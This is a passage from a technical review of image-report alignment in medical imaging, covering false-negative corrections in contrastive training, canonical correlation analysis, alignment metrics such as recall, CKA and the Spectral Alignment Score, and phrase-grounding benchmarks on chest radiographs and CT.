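The part $q_i - p_i$ teaches the model which texts are true, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns this. The part $e_i - q_i$ stays the same throughout training. It pulls the scan toward its own text with strength $1 - 1/m_i$ and away from each of the other true texts with strength $1/m_i$. In the batch of ten, these strengths are 7/8 and 1/8 for a scan with a normal heart.

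Gao and colleagues also counted false negatives in 1,000 real batches from MIMIC-CXR. They used CheXbert labels to find other scans in the same batch for which an individual report sentence was true.

| Sentence | False negatives in a batch of 128 | In a batch of 1,024 | Share of the other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No lung opacity" | 84.9 | 686.3 | 67% |
| "Lung opacity" | 13.7 | 111.2 | 11% |
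| "Fracture" | 2.1 | 17.2 | 2% |

Larger batches make the problem worse. At the start of training, when the model gives every text the same probability, the ratio of the squared lengths of the two parts is

$$\frac{\lVert e_i - q_i\rVert^2}{\lVert q_i - p_i\rVert^2} = \frac{B(m_i - 1)}{B - m_i}$$

for a batch of size *B*. With the counts for "Lung opacity", the misleading part is about 15 times as large as the useful part in a batch of 128, and about 125 times as large in a batch of 1,024. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, models with ordinary targets learned almost nothing at a batch size of 1,024.

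At a batch size of 128 the models did learn, but their accuracy rose and then fell, even though the training loss kept decreasing. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy with zero-shot classification, in which a model compares a scan with short texts naming each disease, without any training on disease labels. A classifier with the same image encoder, trained on labels, showed no such decline. The similarity maps for cardiomegaly also shifted from the heart to markers and medical devices. The share of maps with their peak inside the radiologists' box fell from 39.4% to 21.3%.

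To test whether the shared findings alone could cause these failures, Gao and colleagues built an artificial dataset. Each picture contains two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, whose colours, sizes and materials stand in for medical findings. Training failed in the same two ways, so the failures do not require medical language or images that look like radiographs.

Their correction, CorLIP, divides the target among all texts in the batch whose statements agree with the scan's own report. The table shows the peak and final AUC on MIMIC-CXR when a language model extracts 30 findings from the reports.

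| Training text | Ordinary target, peak → end | Corrected target, peak → end |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.661 → 0.601 | 0.741 → 0.739 |
| Impression | 0.681 → 0.611 | 0.708 → 0.634 |
| Single sentence | 0.682 → 0.665 | 0.758 → 0.758 |

The correction works best for single sentences, where it is easy to tell whether the text is true of a scan, and it did not stop the decline for impressions. With sentences, training remained stable up to a batch size of 2,048, and the phrase-grounding score on MS-CXR rose from 30.7 to 41.6. Doubling the training set from 60,000 to 120,000 pairs was a poor substitute for the correction, raising the best result with ordinary targets only to 0.706. The correction also raised the AUC for single sentences on CT from 0.758 to 0.793.

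A version that used CheXbert's 13 findings reached a higher AUC of 0.816 on MIMIC-CXR, but some of that gain may come from training on nearly the same categories that the test uses. Because CheXbert's labels ignore location, a scan with a left effusion also counts as a match for "right pleural effusion", which removes one training signal for telling left from right.

### Same words, opposite findings

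Other methods correct false negatives by comparing the reports with one another. *FaNe* (2025) measures the similarity of reports with a pretrained text encoder and uses it to find pairs that are wrongly treated as mismatches. *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) applies a similar idea to MRI scans. The difficulty is that similar reports can contradict each other. Consider two invented examples:

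> *Patient A:* Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size normal.
>
> *Patient B:* Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal.

The reports contain the same nine words, so a similarity score based on word counts would treat them as identical, although one patient has fluid around the lung and the other has air. Conversely, Ko and colleagues give "no pleural effusion" and "pleural spaces are clear" as phrases with the same meaning, although they share only the word "pleural".

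Text encoders can do better than word counts because they take word order into account, but they still have trouble with negation. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that extra training on negated phrases improved retrieval for them by nearly 15% but slightly reduced performance on phrases without negation. Rewording a report automatically can also change its meaning. When Ko and colleagues had language models rewrite reports in other styles, a thoracic radiologist accepted 46 of 50 as clinically equivalent.

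### Canonical correlation and variance share

Sun and colleagues measured how much scans and reports have in common without training a dual encoder. They froze an image encoder and a language model that had been developed separately, then compared their features for the same patients.

Their main tool was canonical correlation analysis. If *x* is the feature vector of a scan and *y* that of its report, this method searches for a direction *a* among the image features and a direction *b* among the text features such that the two projections correlate as strongly as possible across patients:

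$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(a\cdot x,\ b\cdot y)$$

The maximum correlation between $a\cdot x$ and $b\cdot y$ is the first canonical correlation. For example, $a\cdot x$ might rise with the amount of fluid around the lungs, and $b\cdot y$ with how clearly the report describes that fluid. The method then finds further pairs of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. On chest CT, the first two canonical correlations were 0.87 and 0.73, so scans and reports share some strong signal.

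The variance share η measures how much of the variation between scans lies along the shared directions. If the rows of *X* are the scan features, $\bar X$ repeats their mean in every row, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the shared directions, then

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert (X-\bar X)\,U\rVert^2}{\lVert X-\bar X\rVert^2}$$

A high correlation does not imply a high η. Suppose that differences in body size and position account for 95% of the variance between scans, and the amount of pleural fluid accounts for 5%. If the reports describe only the fluid, η is 0.05, even if they describe it perfectly. Two scans that are far apart in the feature space then differ mostly in body size and position, which the reports don't describe.

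### Matching scans and reports without pairs

A low η is a serious obstacle for methods that try to align images and texts without knowing which belong together. Such a method searches for a rotation that maps the cloud of image features onto the cloud of text features. It can use only the distances within each cloud, and each direction contributes to these distances in proportion to its variance. With an η of 0.05, 95% of the average squared distance between two scans is unrelated to the reports.

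Sun and colleagues tried this on five datasets. They calculated the fraction of wrong texts that are closer to an image than its own text, and averaged it with the fraction of wrong images that are closer to a text than its own image. A perfect match gives 0 and random matching gives 0.5. The table lists the mean and the best result over several combinations of encoders.

| Dataset | Variance share η | Original features, mean / best | Shared directions scaled eight-fold, mean / best |
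|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photos) | 19–45% | 0.43 / 0.29 | not applicable |
| Flickr30k (photos) | 15–38% | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.23 / 0.07 |
| Clotho (sounds) | 5–28% | 0.48 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| IU X-ray (chest radiographs) | 2–3.5% | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.39 / 0.33 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 0.5–10.5% | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.30 |

They conclude that alignment without pairs succeeded on COCO and failed on the other four datasets. That is slightly too strong, since one combination on Clotho did as well as the best one on COCO. But on CT, all 56 combinations stayed near chance.

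The last column shows an experiment to test whether the low variance share causes the failure. Sun and colleagues used paired data to find the shared directions, then multiplied each scan's deviation from the mean along them by 8. Variance grows with the square of this factor, so the new share is

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{64\,\eta}{64\,\eta + 1 - \eta}$$

This change raises an η of 0.05 to 0.77 and leaves the canonical correlations almost the same. It improved alignment on all four failing datasets. Conversely, shrinking the shared directions on COCO to a quarter worsened the best result from 0.29 to 0.49. Shrinking random directions with the same total variance worsened it less, to 0.40.

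This is good evidence that a low variance share prevents alignment without pairs. A method can also fail by finding a shared direction but reversing it, so that it matches scans showing large effusions to reports that describe none. The results in the last column include a correction for such reversals. On CT, Sun and colleagues could make this correction without pairs by using the skewed distribution of the features, but they needed pairs to correct the average results on the other three datasets. The scaling also requires pairs, so the experiment does not offer a way to align scans and reports without them.

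### How many pairs are enough?

When scans and reports are paired, it matters much less that their shared signal accounts for little of the variance, because canonical correlation analysis rescales all directions to the same variance. The obstacle is then that, with many directions on each side and only a few patients, some pair of directions will correlate strongly by chance. Sun and colleagues reduced each side to its *d* = 64 directions of greatest variance. With 200 pairs, unrelated data would still produce a first canonical correlation of about 0.93.

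A result from random-matrix theory gives the number of pairs at which a real correlation begins to stand out from this noise:

$$n^* = d\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Here *r* is the square of the true canonical correlation. For the strongest direction on CT, *r* is 0.87² = 0.757, so *n\** is 64 × (1 + 1.32), or about 149. For *d* = 64, other correlations require the following numbers:

| True correlation | *r* | Pairs needed |
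|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.757 | 149 |
| 0.73 | 0.533 | 184 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 320 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 775 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 6,464 |

Strong correlations therefore need few pairs, but the number rises steeply for weak ones. For the nine shared directions that Sun and colleagues found on CT, the formula gives between 145 and 1,032 pairs. They tested the theory on 2,550 CT settings, and its predictions for the three largest squared correlations had a median error of 0.016. The error was 0.030 for chest radiographs, the largest of the five datasets.

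The values of η include only detectable directions, so they also depend on the threshold. Sun and colleagues used 649 studies to find the shared directions for chest radiographs and 2,024 patients for CT. By the formula, correlations are detectable above about 0.33 in the radiograph sample and 0.18 in the CT sample. The radiographs may therefore share more weak directions with their reports, and the range of 2–3.5% could be too low. The wide range for CT shows that η depends on the encoders as well as on the scans.

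### LightAlign

Sun and colleagues used these findings to build LightAlign, which connects two frozen encoders with a single linear map. From *n* pairs of scan features *X* and report features *Y*, it computes

$$W = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

This is ridge regression, where α limits the size of the weights to prevent overfitting. The map predicts the features of a new scan's report. A classifier trained only on report features then identifies the findings from this prediction, so no step uses labelled images.

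On CT-RATE, LightAlign reached an AUC of 0.754 with 200 pairs and 0.824 with 5,994. CT-CLIP, a dual encoder trained on the scans and reports of about 20,000 patients, reached 0.733. On scans from a different hospital, LightAlign with 100 CT-RATE pairs slightly outperformed CT-CLIP, at 0.636 against 0.629. LightAlign needed more data for chest radiographs. Its AUC on CheXpert was 0.717 with 200 pairs and 0.862 with 19,858, still below the 0.889 to 0.923 of models trained on MIMIC-CXR, which has up to 377,000 pairs.

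Counting only training pairs overstates LightAlign's advantage over CT-CLIP. LightAlign's image encoder had already learned from CT-RATE scans without reports, and the choice of image encoder accounted for 99% of the variation in AUC across the combinations tested. LightAlign also used a classifier trained on reports, while CT-CLIP compared each scan with short texts such as "No pleural effusion". When LightAlign used short texts too, it needed 800 pairs to match CT-CLIP. But a report classifier does not help every model, since giving one to CT-CLIP lowered its AUC to 0.682.

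These results suggest that scans and reports do share signal, but in few directions. The nine shared directions on CT hold only 8% of the variance in the image features and 7% of that in the report features, yet a few pairs are enough to use them. Some of this signal reflects how ill the patient is. In one test with 1,600 pairs, scoring with short texts gave an AUC of 0.721, but only 0.535 among patients with similar numbers of findings and reports of similar length. The report classifier's AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.696, so it retained more information about individual diseases.

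Recognising a disease is also easier than finding the right report. With one image encoder, a map fitted on all the training pairs still placed about 29% of the wrong texts or scans closer than the correct match. That would make sense if many of the "wrong" reports describe the same findings as the correct one.

All of these measurements concern whole scans and whole reports. LightAlign represents each scan by a single vector, so like other forms of global alignment, it does not show where a finding is. The estimates of 145 to 1,032 pairs also do not apply to matching phrases with regions. A small effusion might account for much more of the variance among patches of the lower lung than among whole scans, and both *d* and *r* could differ.

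## How is alignment measured across a whole dataset?

To measure alignment across a dataset, researchers either test whether a dual encoder can find each scan's report or calculate a score from the geometry of the embeddings. The two methods can give conflicting results.

### Recall at k

To measure recall at k (R@k), a model ranks all N reports in a test set, the gallery, by their similarity to a scan. If $r_i$ is the rank of scan *i*'s own report, then

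$$R@k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the report is among the top k and 0 otherwise. The same test in the other direction ranks the scans for each report.

Random guessing gives an R@k of k/N, where N is the number of candidates, so recall depends heavily on N. In *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers*, Claessens, Viviers and colleagues (2025) tested their model SPECTRE on abdominal CT scans. Its R@1 was 66.4% with 32 candidates, 55.7% with 64 and 44.8% with 128.

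Recall also measures only whether the matching report ranks within the cutoff, so under R@10 a match at rank 11 counts the same as one in last place. And because the candidates for each scan are all reports, recall can't detect the problem that Role and colleagues found in mixed databases, where image queries return other images.

### The cosine margin

The cosine margin is the average similarity of true pairs minus the average similarity of all mismatched pairs:

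$$\Delta_{\cos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} v_i\cdot t_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} v_i\cdot t_j$$

The three patients from the first example had these similarities:

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Scan B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Scan C | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The diagonal averages 0.617 and the other six values average 0.283, so the margin is 0.33. Every scan is closest to its own report, which makes R@1 100%. Small changes to the table show how the two measures can diverge:

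| Change | Cosine margin | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 100% |
| Scan A with report C rises to 0.65, with report B falls to 0.15 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Every similarity drops by 0.30 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Every similarity shrinks to a tenth | 0.03 | 100% |

The margin compares averages, so it doesn't show when a single wrong report outranks the right one. It also depends on how spread out the embeddings are. In a large dataset it can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-R_v^2)(1-R_t^2)}$, where $R_v$ and $R_t$ are the mean resultant lengths of the scan and report embeddings. With the values that Restrepo and colleagues measured for CLIP, this limit is 0.38 on the everyday photos in COCO-QA but only 0.10 on MIMIC-CXR. A small margin on radiographs can therefore result from tightly clustered embeddings as well as from poor matching.

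### CKA and SVCCA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) never compares a scan with a report directly. It uses one table of similarities between all pairs of scans and another between all pairs of reports, and centers both so that their rows and columns average zero. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the centered tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

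*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes centered kernel alignment (CKA) as the cosine of the angle between two tables, one of similarities between patients' scans and one of similarities between their reports. CKA is high when patients with similar scans also have similar reports. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) points out that every pair of patients contributes to the score, so even a small group of misaligned cases can lower it.

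SVCCA builds on canonical correlation analysis. It keeps the directions that explain 99% of the variance in each set of embeddings, finds the canonical correlations between the two reduced sets, and averages them. The average weights all correlations equally, even if one direction explains a third of the variance and another almost none.

Neither CKA nor SVCCA measures whether retrieval would work. Multiplying every report embedding by −1 leaves both scores unchanged, because the similarities among reports stay the same and canonical correlation analysis can flip the sign of its projections. But if a scan's closest report was its own, that report would now be the farthest from it.

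Both scores are also above zero for unrelated data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows with the number of embedding coordinates *d* relative to the number of pairs *n*. For random vectors that spread equally in all directions, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 512 coordinates, that is 0.20 for 2,000 pairs and 0.02 for 25,000. Real embeddings vary mainly in fewer directions, which lowers the baseline.

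Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the pairs many times, recalculating the score each time, and counting only the part of the original score that exceeds the shuffled results. When they did this for general vision and language models, most of the apparent convergence between larger models disappeared from global scores such as CKA, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbors remained.

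### The relative modality gap

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, introduced the relative modality gap (RMG) because the distance between the two means ignores which image belongs to which text and how widely the embeddings spread. If P is the average distance between true partners and W the average distance between two items of the same kind, then

$$\mathrm{RMG} = \frac{P}{W+P}$$

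Distance here is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, and RMG ranges from 0 to 1. Gambetti and colleagues give a different formula, the distance between the means divided by the average spread, but their verbal description and stated range fit the original definition.

RMG has no term for mismatched pairs, so it doesn't show whether a scan is closer to its own report than to others. If the reports were assigned to the wrong patients, the average similarity between scans and their assigned reports would fall by the cosine margin. With a margin of 0.04, P would rise by only 0.02 and RMG would barely change.

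### The Spectral Alignment Score

Gambetti and colleagues designed the Spectral Alignment Score (SAS) to also show which side is responsible for poor alignment. SAS first finds the principal directions of the centered scan embeddings, which are the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. The variance along direction *k* is $\lambda_k$.

The method projects both the scans and the reports onto each direction and calculates the correlation $\rho_k$ between the two projections across all pairs. It then keeps the tenth of the directions with the greatest variance and averages their correlations, ignoring the signs and weighting by variance:

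$$S_{X\to Y} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\,|\rho_k|}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For example, if two directions remain, with variances of 0.08 and 0.02 and correlations of 0.5 and 0.1, the score is (0.04 + 0.002)/0.10 = 0.42. The same procedure with the principal directions of the reports gives $S_{Y\to X}$. SAS is the average of the two scores, and the directional difference is $\Delta_{SAS} = S_{X\to Y} - S_{Y\to X}$.

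Canonical correlation analysis may pair one direction among the scans with a different one among the reports, but SAS uses the same direction for both. Gambetti and colleagues' formula leaves SAS unchanged only if both sets of embeddings rotate together, although they list it as unaffected by rotating either set. If scans and reports had identical two-dimensional embeddings, SAS would be 1, and rotating only the report embeddings by 90 degrees would reduce it to 0. This sensitivity is useful because such a rotation would also ruin retrieval. However, SAS ignores signs, so it can't detect reversed embeddings.

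SAS needs no disease labels, but it requires knowing which report belongs to which scan, although Gambetti and colleagues present it as a check that needs no annotated pairs. Anyone who has those pairings can also measure recall directly.

### General models on medical data

Gambetti and colleagues compared 13 general dual encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, on two natural-image datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two medical ones, ROCO and MIMIC-CXR. Each value below is an average over 26 model-dataset pairs.

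| Measure | Natural | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine margin | 0.202 | 0.039 |
| CKA | 0.459 | 0.203 |
| SVCCA | 0.452 | 0.287 |
| SAS | 0.602 | 0.256 |
| Relative modality gap | 0.734 | 0.721 |

Most scores fell sharply, but the small change in RMG was not statistically significant. Gambetti and colleagues say that nine of their ten measures detect the decline in alignment. One of the nine, CORAL, measures the mismatch between the covariances of the two sets. It fell from 0.078 to 0.057, but a lower CORAL score indicates better alignment. It probably fell because tightly clustered embeddings have small covariances, so the difference between them is also small.

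Retrieval declined too. The average R@1 from image to text was 87.3% on Flickr30k, 18.9% on COCO, 4.1% on ROCO and 0.0% on MIMIC-CXR.

Two medical models, PubMedCLIP and PLIP, also had an R@1 of zero on MIMIC-CXR. Neither was built for chest X-ray reports, since PubMedCLIP was trained on ROCO's figure captions and PLIP on microscope images of tissue. A high SAS does not guarantee good retrieval. On ROCO, PubMedCLIP's SAS was 0.612, about as high as the general models' SAS on natural images, but its R@1 was only 4.7%.

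The zeros on MIMIC-CXR are hard to interpret because Gambetti and colleagues do not give the gallery size, though their total of R@1, R@5 and R@10 in both directions gives some indication of it. Random guessing among N candidates would give a total of 3,200/N percentage points, so PLIP's total of 0.1 matches guessing among about 32,000. Unless PLIP did worse than chance, the gallery probably held tens of thousands of pairs, so these results aren't directly comparable with those from galleries of two or three thousand.

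### Which side is the bottleneck?

The directional difference averaged +0.049 on medical data and −0.008 on natural data, where it was not significantly different from zero. It was positive for all 13 general models on both medical datasets, but much larger on ROCO (+0.082) than on MIMIC-CXR (+0.015). Gambetti and colleagues conclude that medical images contain more structure than their reports can express.

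The definition suggests a different explanation. A positive difference means that the main directions of the images correlate better with the text than the main directions of the text do with the images. Suppose that 80% of the variance in the image embeddings reflects pleural fluid and 20% reflects body position, while 20% of the variance in the report embeddings reflects fluid and 80% reflects writing style. If the correlation is 0.9 for fluid and zero for everything else, $S_{X\to Y}$ is 0.72, $S_{Y\to X}$ is 0.18, and the difference is +0.54. The difference is positive here because most of the variation in the reports has no counterpart in the images.

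Now suppose the images vary mostly with body position and the reports mostly with fluid. The images then contain much that the reports leave out, as Gambetti and colleagues describe, but the difference is −0.54. Their result therefore fits better with text that varies in ways the image embeddings do not track. They suggest something similar in their discussion, mentioning phrasing without a consistent visual counterpart, and acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the explanations.

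This affects which part of a model to improve. Gambetti and colleagues recommend adapting the text encoder when the cosine margin is low and the difference is clearly positive. That would make sense if the text encoder responds too strongly to style. But if the reports describe real findings that the image encoder misses, the image encoder is the part to improve.

### Does SAS predict retrieval?

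On the medical datasets, SAS had a rank correlation of 0.969 with retrieval performance, compared with 0.941 for SVCCA, 0.911 for CKA, and 0.228 for RMG. Gambetti and colleagues do not report this correlation for the cosine margin, the simplest alternative.

The calculation pools 13 results from ROCO with 13 from MIMIC-CXR, and retrieval is much worse on MIMIC-CXR. If every MIMIC-CXR result were lower than every ROCO result in both SAS and retrieval, the rank correlation would be about 0.75 even if SAS were unrelated to retrieval performance within each dataset.

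The reported correlation of 0.969 is higher than that. If the two datasets were completely separated, it would imply an average correlation of about 0.87 within each, which would be impressive. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the models being ranked almost never find the right report. Separate correlations for the two datasets would show how useful SAS is for choosing a model.

Pooling datasets can produce misleading correlations. On the natural-image datasets, SAS had a correlation of −0.540 with retrieval, as if better alignment made retrieval worse. Gambetti and colleagues attribute this to combining COCO and Flickr30k, on which the models rank differently. Pooling can also inflate a positive correlation.

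### Models trained on radiology pairs

Dual encoders trained on scans and their reports perform much better at retrieval. In *LoFi*, Kang, Yang and Li (2026) compared their model with several others on 2,432 chest radiograph studies from MIMIC-CXR. Ko and colleagues tested LLM2CLIP4CXR, which uses a large language model as its text encoder, on 3,394 chest radiograph studies.

For chest CT, most studies use the validation scans of CT-RATE. *Comprehensive language–image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (Wald, Hamamci and colleagues, 2025) introduces COLIPRI, which also learns to generate reports and reconstruct hidden parts of scans. *OrganLens* (2026) describes a model that learns separate representations of organs. *Learning to Read Where to Look* (Ging, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) presents RadFinder, which learned from public datasets and reports from one hospital.

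The table gives recall in percent, from image to report for radiographs and from report to image for CT.

| Model | Source | Candidates | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chest radiographs* | | | | | |
| LoFi | Kang and colleagues | 2,432 | 13.9 | 35.6 | 47.3 |
| CARZero | Kang and colleagues | 2,432 | 11.6 | 29.5 | 40.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | Kang and colleagues | 2,432 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
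| LLM2CLIP4CXR | Ko and colleagues | 3,394 | 18.2 | – | 55.3 |
| CXR-CLIP | Ko and colleagues | 3,394 | 17.5 | – | 55.3 |
| *Chest CT* | | | | | |
| COLIPRI | Wald and colleagues | 1,493 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 46.0 |
| OrganLens | *OrganLens* | 1,564 | – | 36.5 | 46.6 |
| SPECTRE | Claessens and colleagues | 1,564 | – | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| CT-CLIP | Claessens and colleagues | 1,564 | – | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| RadFinder | Ging and colleagues | 3,039 | – | – | 31.5 |

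BiomedCLIP, trained on many kinds of biomedical material, scored far below the chest X-ray models in the same test, so training on chest X-ray pairs evidently matters more than general medical training. But much of the advantage disappears at other hospitals. On Open-I, a separate chest X-ray collection with 1,825 test studies, CXR-CLIP's R@1 fell from 17.5% to 2.9%, and the best version of LLM2CLIP4CXR reached only 5.2%.

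The CT figures do not rank models reliably. SPECTRE had an R@10 of 25.5% with 1,564 candidates, but 18.2% when Ging and colleagues tested it with 3,039 candidates, including several reconstructions of the same scan. COLIPRI's report-to-image R@1 is 15.3% in its own paper and 38.2% in *Jolia* (2026). The OrganLens study trained every model for another five epochs to match scans with reports before testing it. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) does not rank published retrieval scores together because the candidate pools differ.

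### When another patient's report is also correct

Recall counts only the patient's own report as correct. Ko and colleagues point out that this penalizes a model for retrieving a clinically correct report with different wording.

Interchangeable reports limit the recall that even an excellent model can reach. Suppose 200 reports in a gallery describe a normal chest in interchangeable terms. A model that interprets the scans perfectly can only guess among them, so for these patients its R@1 is 0.5% and its R@10 is 5%. It could do better only by using the irrelevant clues that models learn from false negatives during training. Wald and colleagues removed identical reports from their gallery, but this leaves in reports that describe the same findings in different words.

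One alternative is to compare the findings in the retrieved report with those in the patient's own. Ko and colleagues did this with CheXbert, retrieving reports from the MIMIC-CXR training and validation data, and the ranking of models changed. CXR-CLIP found the patient's own report more than twice as often as another model, BC2C (R@1 of 17.5% against 7.6%), but the findings in the reports it retrieved matched slightly less well (macro-F1 of 0.342 against 0.374).

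Other scores use labels to decide which results are relevant. *RadEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating radiology text, defines precision at k as the fraction of the top k reports that share at least one label with the query. Its nDCG score is higher when reports share several labels with the query and when the best matches are ranked first.

The labels must be specific enough to separate good models from bad ones. *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* (2026) used only the labels "normal" and "abnormal". With these labels, CLIP, a general-purpose model, retrieved a report from the correct category 90.5% of the time and an image from the correct category every time.

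Label-based scores can also miss differences that recall detects. When Ging and colleagues trained RadFinder only on short statements about diseases, its R@10 fell from 31.5% to 5.6%, but its score for finding scans with similar disease labels barely changed, from 78.0 to 77.9. The second score compares scans with one another, so it doesn't measure whether they match the text.

Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-Retrieve*, replaced full reports with short search queries. Their benchmark has 5,159 MIMIC-CXR images and 145 queries, and an image counts as relevant only if it meets every condition. They measured the share of relevant images among the top five for CXR-CLIP and for a version they fine-tuned on such queries:

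| Query | CXR-CLIP | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| One finding ("edema") | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Two findings ("edema and consolidation") | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| One present, one absent ("edema and no consolidation") | 20.0% | 42.0% |

The drop for queries with two findings is partly due to rarity, since half of them have fewer than 50 relevant images. Erez and colleagues attribute the poor results on queries with "no" to models treating a negated finding as present. However, only 2.7% of CXR-CLIP's top results for these queries showed both findings. By the benchmark's rules, about 77% lacked the finding that the query asked for, such as edema in a search for "edema and no consolidation".

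The reliability of these scores depends on the labels, which software extracted from the reports. In MIMIC-CXR, 81% of the label entries are blank because the report does not mention the finding. The main benchmark treats a blank as meaning the finding is absent, so an image counts as free of consolidation if its report never mentions consolidation. Erez and colleagues therefore also define a stricter test that requires the report to rule the finding out, which leaves fewer relevant images.

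## How well do phrases land on the right region?

Retrieval scores measure how well a model matches whole scans with whole reports, not whether it links a phrase to the part of the image it describes. To test this link, researchers need scans on which radiologists have marked the findings and matched each mark to report text. Such public datasets are very rare, as *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, so many studies of phrase grounding use MS-CXR.

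### The phrases in MS-CXR

Boecking and colleagues began with radiographs from MIMIC-CXR on which radiologists had marked findings. Some of the marks were ellipses from *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2021). They used the automatic labeller CheXbert to select sentences that mentioned the marked finding, and two radiologists checked whether each sentence matched its mark. The radiologists rejected 222 of 817 candidate pairs from reports and dictations, and 53 of 367 from an older set of pneumonia and pneumothorax annotations. For findings with few examples, radiologists drew new boxes on additional scans. The resulting 1,153 pairs cover 1,047 images.

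The phrases in MS-CXR come from real reports and dictations. To match them, a model has to handle location, severity and unusual wording, whereas a disease label such as "pneumonia" only names the finding. The phrases include "Left apical pneumothorax" and "Widespread infection, less severe on the left". One sentence rules out edema and pneumothorax before mentioning small pleural effusions, and only the effusions have boxes.

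The phrases are still easier than ordinary report sentences because the radiologists removed any that were highly uncertain, depended on an earlier scan, or combined unrelated abnormalities in different parts of the lungs. Every remaining phrase has at least one box, so the dataset can't test whether a model correctly marks nothing for "No pneumothorax".

Boecking and colleagues' counts for the eight findings range from 46 pairs for edema to 333 for cardiomegaly, although they describe the findings as roughly balanced. Cardiomegaly and pneumothorax (237 pairs) make up half of the dataset, so an average over all pairs depends heavily on these two.

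### Scoring a similarity map

The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of a similarity map lies inside the marked region, and the score is the percentage of cases in which it does. A random point hits large regions more often than small ones. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) reports that the average box in the training portion of MS-CXR covers 17% of the image for cardiomegaly and 5% for pneumothorax. A random point would therefore score about three times as high for cardiomegaly as for pneumothorax.

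Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score measure how well two areas overlap. A threshold first turns the map into a mask *B*, which contains every point above a certain brightness. If *R* is the marked region,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B\cap R|}{|B\cup R|}, \qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|B\cap R|}{|B|+|R|}$$

Suppose the region has 8 cells, the mask has 12, and they share 6. The IoU is 6/14, or 0.43, and the Dice score is 12/20, or 0.60. For a single image, either score can be calculated from the other, and Dice is never lower than IoU.

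The choice of threshold strongly affects both scores. Boecking and colleagues averaged the IoU over five fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Other researchers try many thresholds and report the best result. This overstates how well the model would do on a new scan, because they pick the threshold using the same boxes they score against, and a doctor with a new scan has no such boxes.

The best threshold can also depend on how much overlap is required. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested this by converting a chest X-ray classifier's heatmaps to boxes. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% of each map's range shrank the typical box from 5.9 to 1.45 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%.

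The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) needs no threshold. It compares the map's values inside the box with those outside:

$$\mathrm{CNR} = \frac{|\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{in}^2 + \sigma_{out}^2}}$$

Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance of the values. If the values inside the box have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, and those outside have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05, the CNR is 0.4/√0.09, or about 1.33. If both sets of values followed bell curves, a random point inside the box would have a higher value than a random point outside 91% of the time.

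Boecking and colleagues take the absolute difference, so a map that is dark inside the box can score as well as one that is bright there. If the two means in the example were swapped, the map would highlight the area outside the box more than the finding, but the CNR would still be 1.33. Without the absolute value, it would be −1.33. The absolute value also raises the average score of uninformative maps, because chance differences in either direction count as positive.

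### XBench

*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven dual encoders on seven chest X-ray datasets with 36 findings and 12,601 cases. The queries were names of findings, not report phrases. CARZero, a chest X-ray model, had the best pointing score on every dataset. The table compares it with CLIP and BiomedCLIP. All values are percentages, and the last column gives CARZero's IoU at the best threshold.

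| Dataset | CLIP, pointing | BiomedCLIP, pointing | CARZero, pointing | CARZero, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia | 7.4 | 12.6 | 83.7 | 36.5 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 61.6 | 28.0 |
| COVID-19 Rural | 15.6 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 24.3 |
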